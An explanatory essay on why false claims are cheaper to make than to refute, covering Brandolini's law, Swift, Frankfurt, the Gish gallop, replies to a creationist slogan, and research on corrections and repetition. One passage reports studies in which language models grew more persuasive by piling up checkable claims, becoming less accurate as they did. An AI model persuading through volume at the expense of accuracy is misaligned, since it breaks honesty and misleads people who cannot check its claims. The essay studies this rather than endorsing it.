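# Why false claims are easier to make than to refute, and why bad arguments spread

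## What the asymmetry is and where the idea comes from

Brandolini's law, or the bullshit asymmetry principle, is the adage that refuting bullshit takes ten times as much energy as producing it. Alberto Brandolini, an Italian programmer, posted it on Twitter in January 2013. Scientists, journalists and doctors now quote it when they complain about how long it takes to answer a false claim.

A joke about football illustrates the asymmetry. In 2016 Iceland knocked England out of the European Championship. Nine months later an Icelandic doctor, Ásgeir Pétur Thorvaldsson, joked on Twitter that the win had produced a baby boom, and news outlets repeated the claim widely. The claim takes one sentence to make, but checking it requires getting the birth records, estimating how many births to expect in an ordinary month, and testing whether any increase exceeds the usual variation. Researchers did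 this analysis and found no boom.

Jeff Yates, who covers disinformation for Radio-Canada, gave figures for a similar case. A pineapple importer spent 15 minutes making a YouTube video full of medical claims about COVID-19. Yates took three days to check every claim, call experts, transcribe the interviews and write it all up in a form people would read. At eight working hours a day, the ratio is nearly a hundred to one, about ten times Brandolini's.

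In this report, the claimant is the person or system that makes the disputed claim, and the refuter is the one that tries to show that the claim is false or the argument for it is unsound. The checking burden is the time, money or skill needed to find out whether the claim is true.

### Older versions of the complaint

In a 1710 essay on political lying for The Examiner, a Tory weekly, Jonathan Swift complained that "Falsehood flies, and truth comes limping after it." He worried that people learn the truth too late for it to matter. A lie has often achieved its purpose even if people believe it for only an hour, and Swift compared the later correction to a physician finding the right medicine after the patient has died. He still granted at the end of the essay that truth would eventually prevail.

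Frédéric Bastiat, a French economist who campaigned for free trade, complained in *Economic Sophisms* (1845) that his protectionist opponents "need only a few words to set forth a half-truth", while his own side had to answer with "long and arid dissertations". His explanation was that a tariff does its good in one place, where everybody can see it, and spreads its harm thinly over the whole population. One of his examples, in the translation that Mises Daily carries, is a machine that has put 30 workmen out on the street. The job losses are real, but an economist who wants to answer has to follow the money the machine saves into lower prices, then into whatever buyers do with the difference, and then to the people who find work there, whom nobody can point to. Bastiat's later translator, Arthur Goddard, still counted the belief that machinery means fewer jobs among the fallacies in circulation.

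A television talk show prompted Brandolini's adage. He later explained that he had been reading Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, a book on quick intuition and slow reasoning, just before he watched the former prime minister Silvio Berlusconi and the journalist Marco Travaglio attack each other on the show. He posted the adage on 11 January 2013, so the show was probably the previous evening's broadcast of *Servizio Pubblico*. Blitz Quotidiano's *Servizio Pubblico, duello Berlusconi-Santoro. Chi ha vinto?* reports that the broadcast drew more than eight million viewers. The Los Angeles Times' *Italy's Berlusconi squares off against TV host* (2013) describes how Berlusconi read out a list of libel rulings against Travaglio and, after a shouting match, wiped the journalist's chair with a handkerchief before sitting on it.

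This is an odd origin for the law, because in both reports Berlusconi attacked his critic's record rather than telling a short lie that took all night to answer. Brandolini also had no measurement behind the factor of ten. He wrote "an order of magnitude" in a tweet, and it caught on after somebody posted a photograph of his slide at a software conference in May 2014. The blogger Uriel Fanelli had published much the same idea in Italian in 2010, but Brandolini said he found that post only afterwards. Measurements of the effort involved, such as those for machine-written bug reports, came later.

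### The liar and the bullshitter

The word "bullshit" already had an exact sense in philosophy. *On bullshit* (Frankfurt, 1988) distinguishes the bullshitter from the liar by their attitude to the truth. A liar has to think he knows what is true. He replaces a particular truth that would hurt him with a falsehood that has to fit the facts around it. The bullshitter has no such constraint, because he does not care whether what he says is true so long as it suits his purpose. He hides this indifference from his listeners, whereas the liar hides that he is leading them away from the truth. Swift had described the same indifference in The Examiner, where he attacked the Earl of Wharton as a statesman who never considered whether a proposition was true, only whether it was "convenient for the present minute".

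This distinction affects who has to check a claim. A careful speaker checks it before making it, while a bullshitter leaves all the checking to whoever wants to object. But Frankfurt warns that the bullshitter's freedom does not necessarily make his task easier than the liar's. He points to advertising, public relations and politics, where skilled people use market research and opinion polls to get every word right. Some bullshit is therefore very expensive to produce, and the only work its makers avoid is finding out whether it is true.

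Critics have since objected that indifference to truth cannot be the essence of bullshit, because some bullshitters take care to say only what is true. A witness who avoids an awkward question by giving accurate but irrelevant details would be an example. And many people who spread falsehoods do care about the truth and believe what they are saying. Someone who forwards a rumour in good faith has done no more checking than Frankfurt's bullshitter, so the ease of making a claim does not depend on bad character.

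### Three claims in one adage

People who quote Brandolini may mean that refuting a claim takes more effort than making it, that a falsehood reaches more people than its correction, or that a refutation fails to change the minds of people who see it. Brandolini's sentence includes only the first claim, and any of the three can be true without the others.

In 1989, for example, two chemists announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature on a laboratory bench, a claim known as cold fusion. One anomalous experiment won them enormous attention, and other scientists spent a great deal of effort finding out what had gone wrong. They succeeded in refuting the claim, and most physicists dropped the idea.

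The reverse happened after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, when a rumour spread online that the dead included a pupil who had survived the Sandy Hook school shooting. Refuting it took only a glance at the names of the three people the bombs had killed, but more than 92,000 people shared it.

A refutation can also fail even if it takes little effort and reaches everyone who heard the claim. People may still believe the claim because they distrust the refuter or because giving it up would set them against their own community. In a milder failure, which psychologists call the continued influence effect, a falsehood continues to shape people's reasoning after a correction.

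Faster correction would have helped with the problem Swift described, but not much with Bastiat's, which was that the answer was long. In *Economic Sophisms*, Bastiat wrote out the long analysis once so that legislators who had no time to do it themselves could use his. The same refutation could then be used many times, but this doesn't help with a listener who won't accept the answer, whatever its length.

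### Four causes

In the 1780s George Horne, an English clergyman and later Bishop of Norwich, ran into four difficulties at once while defending Christianity against sceptics. The plainest was that answering a question took more effort than asking it. In *Letters on Infidelity*, he complained that "pertness and ignorance may ask a question in three lines" and that the answer would take thirty pages.

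He also complained that after the thirty-page answer came out, somebody would ask the same question again the next year "as if nothing had ever been written upon the subject". A claimant who persists forces the refuter to repeat the work or give up.

Horne added that people in general like short objections better than long answers. A slogan is also easier to remember than its rebuttal. Repetition helps the slogan further, because people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have seen or heard it before (the illusory truth effect).

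His last difficulty was that he expected to keep only readers with the learning and patience to study both sides. Everyone else has to judge a technical argument by something other than its content, perhaps the speaker's confidence or credentials.

The asymmetry is not evidence of which side is right. Horne's sceptical opponents would hardly have agreed that they were spreading error. Anyone who has to give long answers can make Horne's complaint, even if the answers are wrong, and a three-line question may be a good one.

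### Why refuting might cost more

In 2019 a group of statisticians and their readers argued online about whether the adage was true and, where it was, why. One explanation they considered was that it takes much more evidence to show conclusively that something is false than to suggest it might be true. For example, suppose a small study finds an effect that only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance. Even if the effect were real and exactly as large as reported, a repeat of the same size would miss the threshold about half the time. A failed repeat therefore proves little, and refuting the claim requires a much bigger study than the original.

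Another explanation was that people who are willing to misrepresent evidence are probably also less willing to correct their errors and more likely to attack whoever points them out. Critics then stay silent to avoid a personal fight. This would explain why some false claims survive even though any competent person could refute them, and Berlusconi's handkerchief is a better example of this than of the adage. But the explanation was a conjecture, and nobody in the discussion had data on how often critics give up for this reason.

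The most general suggestion was that there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right. Any set of facts is consistent with many false accounts as well as the true one. Someone who does not care about the truth can choose any of these false accounts, including one that is especially hard to test, while the person refuting it has to find the particular fact that contradicts it. This partly explains why there are so many false claims. It does not by itself make each one hard to refute, since a sum has endless wrong answers and the same quick check rules out all of them.

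Some participants rejected the law altogether. One pointed out that mathematicians need very little time to dispose of most wrong proofs of famous conjectures. Another proposed counterexample was Brian Wansink's research on eating habits. He built up this work over decades, and critics exposed its statistical errors with far less effort. But the critics also spent much of their energy getting people with authority to act, and by then some of his conclusions had entered popular wisdom about food, among people who had never heard of him.

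### Which falsehoods get counted, and what a refuter has to show

Most false claims convince nobody, and nobody refutes them. The examples of Brandolini's law that people remember are claims that caught on, perhaps because they flattered a prejudice or because somebody with money promoted them. Anyone who judges from these alone will overestimate the asymmetry. Suppose a false post takes ten seconds to write and one post in a thousand catches on. Together, the claimants then spend 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours, for each post that catches on. Someone who refutes only those posts, at three hours each, spends about as much time as the claimants do.

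Refuters are at a greater disadvantage when they have to answer early, before anyone can tell which posts will catch on, and Swift's point was that late answers are often worthless. Spreading a claim also takes work. A rumour that took its inventor no effort may owe its success to thousands of people who each spent a few seconds passing it on, and a handful of refuters then have to match their combined effort.

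Refuters can also make their job harder by trying to prove a conclusion false when they could show that the evidence for it is weak. The statisticians' example was a claim that beautiful parents are more likely than others to have daughters. Proving that there is no difference at all is nearly impossible. Even testing for a gap of one percentage point would take about 20,000 births in each group, which brings the standard error of the difference (the typical error due to chance) down to half a point. Showing that a small study cannot support the claim takes one line of arithmetic. With 1,500 births in each group, the standard error is about 1.8 points, so chance alone would produce a gap of over one point more than half the time.

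Arguing this way puts the burden of proof on the claimant, who must supply evidence or lose the argument. The refuter then either has a specific proof to attack or can say in one sentence that the claimant offered none. This saves the refuter work only if the audience accepts the rule. To many listeners, "the study is too small to tell" sounds like an admission that the claim may well be true, and the claimant can quote it as one.

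## Creationists on the debating stage

Asking for evidence still takes time, and each side in a stage debate has only so many minutes. Scientists in the United States learned how much this matters from Duane Gish, who toured the country debating evolution. Gish was a biochemist with a doctorate from Berkeley who became vice-president of the Institute for Creation Research (ICR), a creationist organisation in San Diego. According to *Debating the ICR's Duane Gish* (Trott, 1994), he had taken part in well over 300 debates by 1994.

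One of Gish's opponents was Russell Doolittle, a protein chemist at the University of California at San Diego. The television preacher Jerry Falwell's *Old Time Gospel Hour* sponsored their 50-minute debate in October 1981. Heard's *Creationism Debate Planned For TV and State Legislatures* (1981) announced it in advance. Each man had 18 minutes for his opening statement. According to Christianity Today's *How am I going to face my wife?* (1981), Doolittle used so much of his time reading out and criticising a creationist text on dinosaurs that he never got through his slides of evidence for evolution. "I'm devastated," he said afterwards.

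The name for Gish's method, the "Gish Gallop," comes from Eugenie Scott's *Debates and the Globetrotters* (1994). Scott, an anthropologist, ran the National Center for Science Education (NCSE), which defends the teaching of evolution. She used the term for debates in which the creationist talks for 45 minutes or an hour and makes far more errors than anyone could correct in the time left. People now use it for the tactic of making so many weak arguments so fast that the opponent cannot answer them all. The term has also spread to politics. Scientific American (2024) applied it to Donald Trump's performance in that June's presidential debate.

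### What an adequate answer takes

In Scott's example, a creationist tells the audience that Stephen Jay Gould, a famous palaeontologist, said the fossil record does not support gradual evolution. The claim takes one sentence, but the opponent has to explain that Gould was talking about how fast species change and never doubted that they evolve. He should probably add that a famous scientist's opinion would not settle the matter anyway. Many listeners know little biology, so he may first have to explain what the fossil record looks like.

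A claim that Gish made on public television in July 1983 was harder to answer, because nobody could find the evidence for it. Doolittle had said that human proteins closely resemble those of chimpanzees, which suggests a common ancestor. Gish replied that other proteins would make humans look closer to bullfrogs or chickens than to chimpanzees. In *Scientific Creationism and Error* (1986), Schadewald describes his attempts to check this. The biochemists he asked had never heard of such proteins. Gish ignored his first letter and answered the second by referring him to Garniss Curtis, a geochronologist at Berkeley. Curtis said he had once heard a rumour about frog proteins at a conference and had joked that the frog was an enchanted prince.

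To prove that no such protein exists, a refuter would have to compare every protein in the three species. The sensible reply, which takes five seconds, is to ask for the sequence (the order of the protein's amino acids), as Doolittle had supplied for his. Schadewald asked in person at a conference in 1983, and Gish promised to send it. Gish still had not produced it in February 1985, when audience members shouted "Bullfrog!" during his closing remarks at a debate in Minnesota. Schadewald was still waiting when he wrote his article a year later.

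When Gish did offer an answer about chickens, he changed the subject. Scientists say that two human proteins, lysozyme and lactalbumin, evolved from the same precursor. Gish argued that human lysozyme should then be closer to human lactalbumin than to chicken lysozyme, and it isn't. A listener has to notice that he is now comparing two different proteins, when the question was about the same protein in three species. Human and chimpanzee lysozyme are identical, and chicken lysozyme differs from them at 51 of 130 positions. The physicist Crockett Grabbe misunderstood the argument and accused Gish of a claim he had not made, which allowed Gish to attack him for the mistake.

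Refuting Gish's claim about the bombardier beetle was much easier. The beetle sprays its enemies with a hot chemical mixture. Gish said that two of the ingredients, hydrogen peroxide and hydroquinone, explode on contact, so the beetle must have had a chemical inhibitor from the start or it would have blown itself up. Early in 1978 Bill Thwaites and Frank Awbrey of San Diego State University mixed the two in front of their class, and nothing exploded. Gish later blamed another creationist's faulty translation and said he had corrected his book. But Schadewald heard him use false arguments about the beetle in a debate in January 1980, before an audience that had presumably not seen the demonstration.

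By 1994 Gish had a new insect example, the butterfly. At Kutztown University in Pennsylvania, he challenged the astronomer Carlson Chambliss to explain how one could evolve. Chambliss declined because it was not his field. Trott, who was in the audience, thought this answer was poorly received because Gish had been talking about every field with apparent competence.

### Ten minutes each

Suppose a speaker makes one claim every 20 seconds, or 30 in ten minutes. If each answer takes two minutes, an opponent with the same ten minutes answers five and leaves 25 unanswered. A longer debate doesn't help, because the opponent still answers only one claim in six. With 45 minutes each, the opponent leaves 113 of 135 claims unanswered. To answer them all, the opponent would need six times as long as the speaker, or answers that take only 20 seconds.

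Gish's opponents sometimes accepted formats that gave them less time to answer his opening speech than he had to deliver it. Kenneth Saladin of Georgia College debated him at Auburn University in 1988. The transcript, Saladin's *Evolution vs. Creationism*, records that each man had 45 minutes to open, 15 and then 5 for rebuttals, and 5 to close. Saladin spoke first, so he had 25 minutes to answer a 45-minute speech. At the rates above, Gish could make 135 claims in that speech and Saladin could answer 12 of them.

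One claim every 20 seconds is an illustration, and Gish may not have come near that rate. *Saladin's Assessment of the Debate* (1988) lists about nine subjects in Gish's 25-minute opening, from the Big Bang to the monarch butterfly, which is nearly three minutes for each. Since every subject contained several claims, he probably spent somewhere between 20 seconds and three minutes on each claim.

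Scott proposed a different format. The creationist would speak for ten minutes on one agreed topic, the opponent would reply for five, and the creationist would get two more. Then they would swap roles. The refuter gets only half as long as the claimant, so judged by time alone he is worse off than before. But he benefits from the single topic, because claims on one topic often rest on the same mistake and one explanation can refute several of them. Scott reported that the ICR refused every debate offered on these terms.

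True claims can also take longer to answer than to make. In 2014 Bill Nye, a science presenter, debated the creationist Ken Ham. Windypundit's *How Bill Nye Debates Creationism* (2014) quotes Nye's account, in which he moves quickly from kangaroos that would have had to get from Noah's ark to Australia, to ice with 680,000 annual layers, to trees older than the 6,000 years Ham allows for the Earth. Ham would have needed much longer to answer these points than Nye took to make them. Scott defined the gallop, for a newspaper column that NCSE reported in 2023, as a flood of information, "accurate or not".

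The effect of 25 unanswered claims depends on how the audience judges the debate. If listeners count arguments, the galloper wins easily. If they halve their trust in his other claims each time one is refuted, then after five refutations his remaining 25 claims together carry less weight than one claim did at the start.

The Gish gallop is a bad strategy if a single exposed falsehood is enough to discredit the speaker, because it gives the opponent more targets. Suppose one claim in ten has a flaw that anybody could grasp in two minutes. A speaker who makes five claims has a 41 per cent chance of including at least one such claim. With 30 claims, the chance is 96 per cent.

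### Do more arguments persuade more?

Catapano, in *15 reasons you should read this article!*, asked 249 people whether many or few arguments would be more persuasive, and 59 per cent chose many. Older experiments that she describes partly support that view. In one, people who imagined themselves as jurors thought the defendant guiltier as the prosecution's arguments increased from one to four to seven, and less guilty as the defence's arguments increased. In another, students read either three or nine arguments for a campus policy. Students with little stake in the policy found nine more persuasive, even when the arguments were weak. Those with more at stake read more carefully and found nine weak arguments less persuasive than three.

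Catapano and her colleagues then ran three experiments of their own, using restaurant reviews and endorsements of coffee. Writers who gave nine or ten favourable points seemed more knowledgeable to readers than those who gave one or three, but also more biased. These two impressions roughly cancelled out, so the extra arguments added little or nothing.

Weak arguments can also make a good one less persuasive. In *The paradox of argument strength*, Obermaier and Koch told German participants about a plan to rebuild a railway line. Those who read only that it would save passengers 30 minutes rated the plan 3.75 out of 5. Those who also read that the track would be less curvy and the ride smoother and quieter rated it 3.47. In a later experiment on health check-ups, the strong argument scored 3.56 alone, 3.11 with three weak arguments, and 4.07 with three moderately good ones.

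These results may not apply well to Gish's audiences, because weak arguments dilute strong ones only when listeners can tell that they are weak. Obermaier and Koch chose arguments that people had already rated as weak, whereas a claim about bullfrog proteins sounds impressive to anyone who can't check it.

Experiments with chatbots suggest that listeners often can't tell whether a claim is true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with nearly 77,000 people about British political issues. Across the persuasion strategies they compared, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of attitude change on a 100-point scale. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

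Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then tested AI systems against people, including elite competitive debaters. The AI was more persuasive than the debaters, even after the researchers coached the debaters. When the researchers restricted the AI to a human's length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

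This is fairly good evidence that making more claims persuades people who cannot check them. It isn't conclusive, because slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims, and the comparison across the 13 groups is only a correlation. The AI also had no opponent to contradict it, unlike a debater on a stage.

### When somebody answers back

In 2019, two psychologists at the University of Erfurt in Germany published six experiments on the effects of replying to a science denier. Their 1,773 participants, in Germany and the United States, heard or read an interview with a denier. In five experiments he attacked a vaccine against an invented disease called dysomeria, and in the other he argued against action on climate change. The researchers randomly assigned participants to get either no reply or one in which an advocate for science corrected the facts, exposed the denier's technique,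 or did both. If the denier demanded that the vaccine be 100 per cent safe, for example, the advocate could describe its safety record or point out that no medical product can meet that standard.

The researchers measured attitudes and intentions (such as the intention to get vaccinated) before and after. Overall, the discussions lowered attitudes by 0.32 standard deviations and intentions by 0.21. Replying reduced the harm:

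| Comparison | Gain in attitude (standard deviations) | Gain in intention (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| An advocate replied, against no reply | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Facts corrected, against facts not corrected | 0.21 | 0.33 |
| Technique exposed, against technique not exposed | 0.31 | 0.31 |

Doing both was not detectably better than doing one. There was also no sign of a backfire effect, in which a correction strengthens the false belief, even among American conservatives and people who already distrusted vaccines. But in five of the six experiments, the audience generally ended up less favourable than it had started, even when an advocate replied.

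The same psychologists and a colleague then tested whether bringing more advocates would help. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch (2020), in *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, showed 887 people, nearly all of them students, a mock television discussion with either three advocates and three deniers or five advocates and one denier. They found no evidence that outnumbering the denier helped, even when all the guests spoke, though the extra advocates added no new arguments. A short warning beforehand did help. It explained that a programme can create a false balance by giving unequal positions equal weight. In both experiments that tested the warning, it protected people's intention to get vaccinated and their confidence in the vaccine, but it improved their general attitudes in only one.

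Losing one's temper made arguments only slightly less persuasive in four experiments by Schmid and Werner (2023), reported in *Hostility has a trivial effect on persuasiveness of rebutting science denialism*. The 3,226 American participants read social media arguments about vaccines or genetically modified food, and some versions contained swearing, insults and words in capitals. Participants judged the hostile writers less competent. In the largest experiment, a polite reply improved attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations compared with no reply, and a hostile one by 0.32.

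None of these experiments included a Gish gallop. The denier made a claim or two, and the advocate had time to answer. The experiments show that answering is better than silence when an answer is possible, but they don't show what happens when the other 25 claims go unanswered.

### Whether to turn up

Scott advised scientists to refuse formal debates. She wrote that the organisers recruited heavily from churches, and that the audience came to cheer for its champion and see the scientist lose, much as people go to see the Harlem Globetrotters beat a team of nobodies. Afterwards, some of the audience would go home and put pressure on the local science teacher.

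This conflicts with the Erfurt results less than it seems. In the experiments, everyone heard the denier whether or not an advocate took part. In real life, refusing may cancel the event, which the Erfurt researchers agreed would be the best outcome. Accepting may also attract people who would not have attended a creationist lecture.

Suppose a good reply halves the harm to each listener, and 400 people would come to hear the creationist alone. The scientist should accept a debate that would draw 700, because half the harm to 700 people equals the full harm to 350, but he should decline one that would draw 1,000. If a broadcast will go ahead anyway to much the same audience, he should take part, because his reply reduces the harm without adding many listeners. Scott herself was happy to appear with creationists on radio and television, where she could interrupt Gish and ask what his model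 predicted.

She may have been too pessimistic about audiences. In the 2019 experiments, replies helped conservatives more than liberals, although the researchers had not designed the studies to test this and called the result only suggestive. Saladin expected a hard time at Auburn, in a small town in the Deep South. By his account, the audience of about 800 asked questions that were surprisingly hostile to Gish. He is not a neutral witness, but he had also prepared much better than Chambliss or Doolittle.

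### Choosing a target and preparing the answers

The journalist Mehdi Hasan advises debaters to pick the galloper's most ridiculous claim, refuse to move on until they have demolished it, and tell the audience what the tactic is called. This works if the audience treats one exposed falsehood as a reason to distrust the rest. It works less well with listeners who count arguments, because refuting one claim out of 30 leaves 29 unanswered, while refuting five would leave 25.

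Naming the tactic may persuade people to stop counting. The Erfurt experiments offer some support, since exposing a technique worked about as well as correcting facts. But the techniques they tested were faults in single arguments, such as impossible expectations. Nobody in the experiments accused the denier of making too many claims.

Saladin showed how preparation can shorten an answer. Gish liked to cite the palaeontologist Alfred Romer as saying that bats appear fully developed in the middle Eocene, with no trace of ancestors. Saladin held up Romer's book and read from an earlier chapter, which says that early Eocene bats are hard to tell apart from their insect-eating ancestors. A reply like this takes much less than two minutes and casts doubt on Gish's other quotations, which Saladin would otherwise have had to check one by one in front of the audience.

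He could do this because he had debated Gish before. In 1984 he had worked frantically through the intermission to prepare his first rebuttal. In 1988 he brought a rebuttal based on the 1984 speech and a card file for anything new, and spent the intermission chatting with the audience. After watching Chambliss, Trott also advised getting the transcripts, because Gish gives the same presentation every time.

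Gish had to prepare his speech only once, while most of his opponents started from scratch. If 300 of them each spent 40 hours preparing, they spent 12,000 hours in total on answers to much the same material. A shared catalogue avoids most of this duplication. The TalkOrigins Archive, a website about evolution and creationism, publishes an index of creationist claims, edited by Mark Isaak. Each entry states a claim, cites someone who has made it, and gives a short response with references. Someone preparing to debate a creationist can find the entry on the bombardier beetle in a minute or two.

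The Erfurt psychologists suggested preparing even less. They sorted arguments against vaccination into five topics and five techniques, so an advocate who replies only by topic, or only by technique, needs just five prepared messages.

A catalogue saves the speaker research, but the speaker still has to explain the answer on stage. It also can't include a claim that nobody has heard before, such as the bullfrog protein claim in July 1983.

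## A slogan against evolution and the replies to it

Social media leaves even less room for an answer than a debating stage does. One slogan against evolution suits it well: "If humans descended from monkeys, why are there still monkeys?" The slogan is only ten words long, and because it is a question, the person who posts it doesn't have to defend a claim.

### The argument behind the question

The question implies that if humans had descended from monkeys, there would be no monkeys left. Since there are monkeys, the argument goes, humans did not descend from them. The logic is valid, so a refuter has to attack the first premise, which is left unstated in the slogan.

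Three mistakes make that premise seem plausible. The first is to think that today's monkeys are our ancestors. They are more like cousins, because humans and the monkeys of Africa and Asia share an ancestor that lived roughly 25 to 30 million years ago. The second is to picture evolution as a ladder that a whole species climbs, when it is more like a tree whose branches grow side by side. People may also think that a new species must replace an old one, but new species often arise when part of a population moves away and the rest stay.

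The short reply, "we didn't descend from monkeys", corrects only the mistake about ancestry. Someone who still pictures evolution as a ladder can ask why there are still apes, and people do post that version. The reply also invites a quibble, because the shared ancestor would probably have looked like a monkey to most of us. A full reply has to explain ancestry, branching and migration before it returns to monkeys, and by then the refuter seems to be changing the subject. Little and Sulik (2025) describe this as a double challenge in *How do you argue with a science denial meme?*, because pointing out the misunderstanding can look like an inability to answer, and a brief answer has to skip over it.

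### A hundred replies from Twitter

To see how people answer the slogan in practice, Little and Sulik collected the first 100 replies they found on Twitter that tried to counter it, leaving out racist ones. Of these, 42 contained insults, 32 contained facts about evolution and 28 contained analogies, with some containing more than one. Most of the insults called the poster stupid or ignorant.

Nearly all the analogies copied the form of the slogan, as in "If you are descended from your grandparents, why do you still have cousins?" Other people asked why there are still Catholics if the Church of England split off from them, or why there are still wolves if dogs evolved from wolves. One person asked why there are still caterpillars if butterflies evolved from caterpillars. A caterpillar turns into a butterfly during its own life, so this analogy is wrong and reinforces the picture of evolution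 as a ladder.

Little and Sulik then asked 505 Americans to rate the slogan and some replies. They recruited roughly equal numbers of people who agreed that humans developed from earlier species (250) and people who did not (255). The second group included 119 people who had answered "don't know", so not everyone in it was a convinced creationist. The insults about schooling were wrong, because the two groups reported about the same level of education. However, those who accepted evolution scored 78 per cent on a science quiz, and the others scored 56 per cent.

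Everyone rated the slogan first and then three replies in random order. One reply was a literal explanation that corrected one of the three mistakes. The other two were analogies about family, religion or technology. One copied the slogan's form, and the other made its comparison in a plain sentence, such as "Same reason your birth wouldn't cause the death of your cousins." Participants rated each one from 0 to 100 on how well they saw the point, how effective the reasoning was and how much it persuaded them.

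| Comparison | Difference in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Literal explanation, against analogies | +19.7 | 16.4 to 22.8 |
| Analogy copying the slogan's form, against plain analogy | −4.4 | −8.0 to −0.7 |
| Religious analogy, against technological analogy | −5.0 | −9.7 to −0.5 |
| Religious analogy, against family analogy | −5.2 | −10.2 to −0.3 |
| Seeing the point of the replies, against the slogan: people who accept evolution | +3.0 | −1.5 to 7.6 |
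| Seeing the point of the replies, against the slogan: people who do not | −13.8 | −18.1 to −9.1 |

The literal explanations did better than the analogies on all three questions and in both groups. On average, people who did not accept evolution rated them about as effective and persuasive as the slogan. But for each extra point of distrust in science, on a scale from 0 to 5, people rated the slogan about 10 points more persuasive and the literal explanations about 10 points less persuasive. The most distrustful participants still preferred the slogan.

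It isn't clear why the witty analogies did so badly. Readers have to work out what cousins or Catholics have to do with monkeys, and may feel mocked, but Little and Sulik had no data on that. The literal replies were also longer, with 19 to 30 words compared with at most 17 for the analogies, so some of their advantage may have come from saying more. The experiment didn't test an analogy followed by an explanation, which is how a teacher would probably use one.

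The ratings also don't show whether anyone changed their mind. The Erfurt experiments on spoken rebuttals measured attitudes before and after, but Little and Sulik asked people only how persuaded they felt immediately after reading. They did not ask whether participants could recall the explanation a week later or would pass it on. A slogan probably has its biggest advantage in being remembered and repeated. Someone who found the tree explanation convincing may remember a month later only that there was some answer to the question about monkeys.

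### Repetition

People will also have come across the slogan many times by then. In 1977 the psychologist Lynn Hasher and her colleagues asked people to rate the truth of trivia statements over several sessions, repeating some statements and showing others only once. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* recounts this first demonstration of the illusory truth effect, in which people rated the repeated statements as truer whether or not they were true. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* gives the usual explanation, which is that a repeated claim is easier to process, and people take the feeling of ease as a sign of truth without noticing where it came from.

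Repeating a statement makes people rate it as truer, by 0.37 standard deviations in the newest meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of many studies). *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and adjusted for signs that small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. The effect is modest. If ratings follow a bell curve, repetition alone would move an average statement from the middle of the range to above about 64 per cent of new statements.

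Knowing the right answer gives little protection against repetition. *How False Beliefs Form and How to Correct Them* (Fazio, 2022) reports that repetition raises truth ratings even for statements that contradict what people already know. The climate study found the same for sceptical claims among people who endorse climate science. Psychologists disagree about whether this effect holds for absurd claims. *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?* (Bowes and Fazio, 2026) cites experiments in which repetition made even highly implausible statements seem truer, whereas Ye and colleagues cite others in which it did not reliably do so for extremely implausible ones.

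Most of this research used trivia, and the effect was only 0.17 for news headlines. Ye and colleagues also mention research in which repetition did not reliably make headlines phrased as questions more believable. The monkey slogan is a question, so repetition may do less for it than for a statement such as "evolution is only a theory". Repetition could still make the slogan's unstated premise seem more natural, but Little and Sulik did not test repetition.

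The effect depends heavily on what people do when they first meet a claim. It was 0.10 when researchers asked people to judge whether the claim was true and 0.42 when people did an unrelated task. When people got some sign that a statement was false, the effect reversed slightly, to −0.18, meaning they trusted the repeated statement less than a new one. Telling people afterwards that a statement was false seemed to work best, but that finding rests on only seven results. Simple "false" labels had no reliable effect, and a general warning that some of the statements might be false made no detectable difference.

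### What a retraction leaves behind

A correction can fail even when people remember it, a problem known as the continued influence effect. In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read short messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned cans of oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Most readers could recall the correction, but many still mentioned the paint and gas when asked what might have caused the explosions or the thick smoke.

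This is probably because the paint and gas explained the fire, and the correction removed that explanation without supplying another. Readers relied on the false detail less when a later message gave them a different cause, such as evidence of arson. In *The continued influence effect and situation models*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2026) tested the underlying idea that people reason from a mental picture of the event and do not completely update it. They gave 435 people a made-up news report with a retraction, examined the picture each reader had formed, and found evidence for this idea.

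The effect doesn't always appear. *Did he or didn't he?* reports three experiments in which people read something bad about a person and then a retraction. One experiment found a small lasting influence on their opinion of the person, and the other two found none. People may find it easier to drop an accusation than a cause, because they can make sense of a person without the accusation, while retracting the cause of a fire leaves the fire unexplained.

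A reply to the monkey question has to fill the same kind of gap. Someone who hears only that evolution "doesn't work like that" still has no explanation for why there are monkeys, and may fall back on the ladder. The tree provides an explanation, which may be partly why the literal explanations did well. Repeating the slogan before correcting it also seems to help. *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction* used fictional news stories and found that a retraction worked better, and readers remembered it better, when it explicitly reminded them of the original claim.

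### How corrections fade

For *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation*, Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues (2022) gave 410 Americans corrections of 16 false claims, such as the claim that mercury in vaccines causes harm. Each correction was about 57 words long, cited a reputable source and explained the mistake. Participants believed the false claims in 12 per cent of cases immediately afterwards and in 27 per cent a month later.

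Most of this increase seems to be due to forgetting. The researchers also asked participants whether they had been told each claim was true or false. The share of cases in which someone remembered the correction but believed the claim anyway stayed at 6 or 7 per cent, while the share in which someone believed the claim and thought the researchers had presented it as true rose from 4 to 16 per cent. These figures do not prove that forgetting came first, because people who no longer remember what they were told may guess from what they now believe. But 78 per cent of those who believed a claim after a month had remembered it as false on the day of the correction.

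Participants also read confirmations of 16 facts, and their belief in those faded too. It faded less than the effect of the corrections did, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers compared true and false claims that participants had initially been similarly wrong about. The refuter is therefore at a disadvantage mostly because he comes second and needs people to remember something new, while the person who made the claim can rely on what they already thought.

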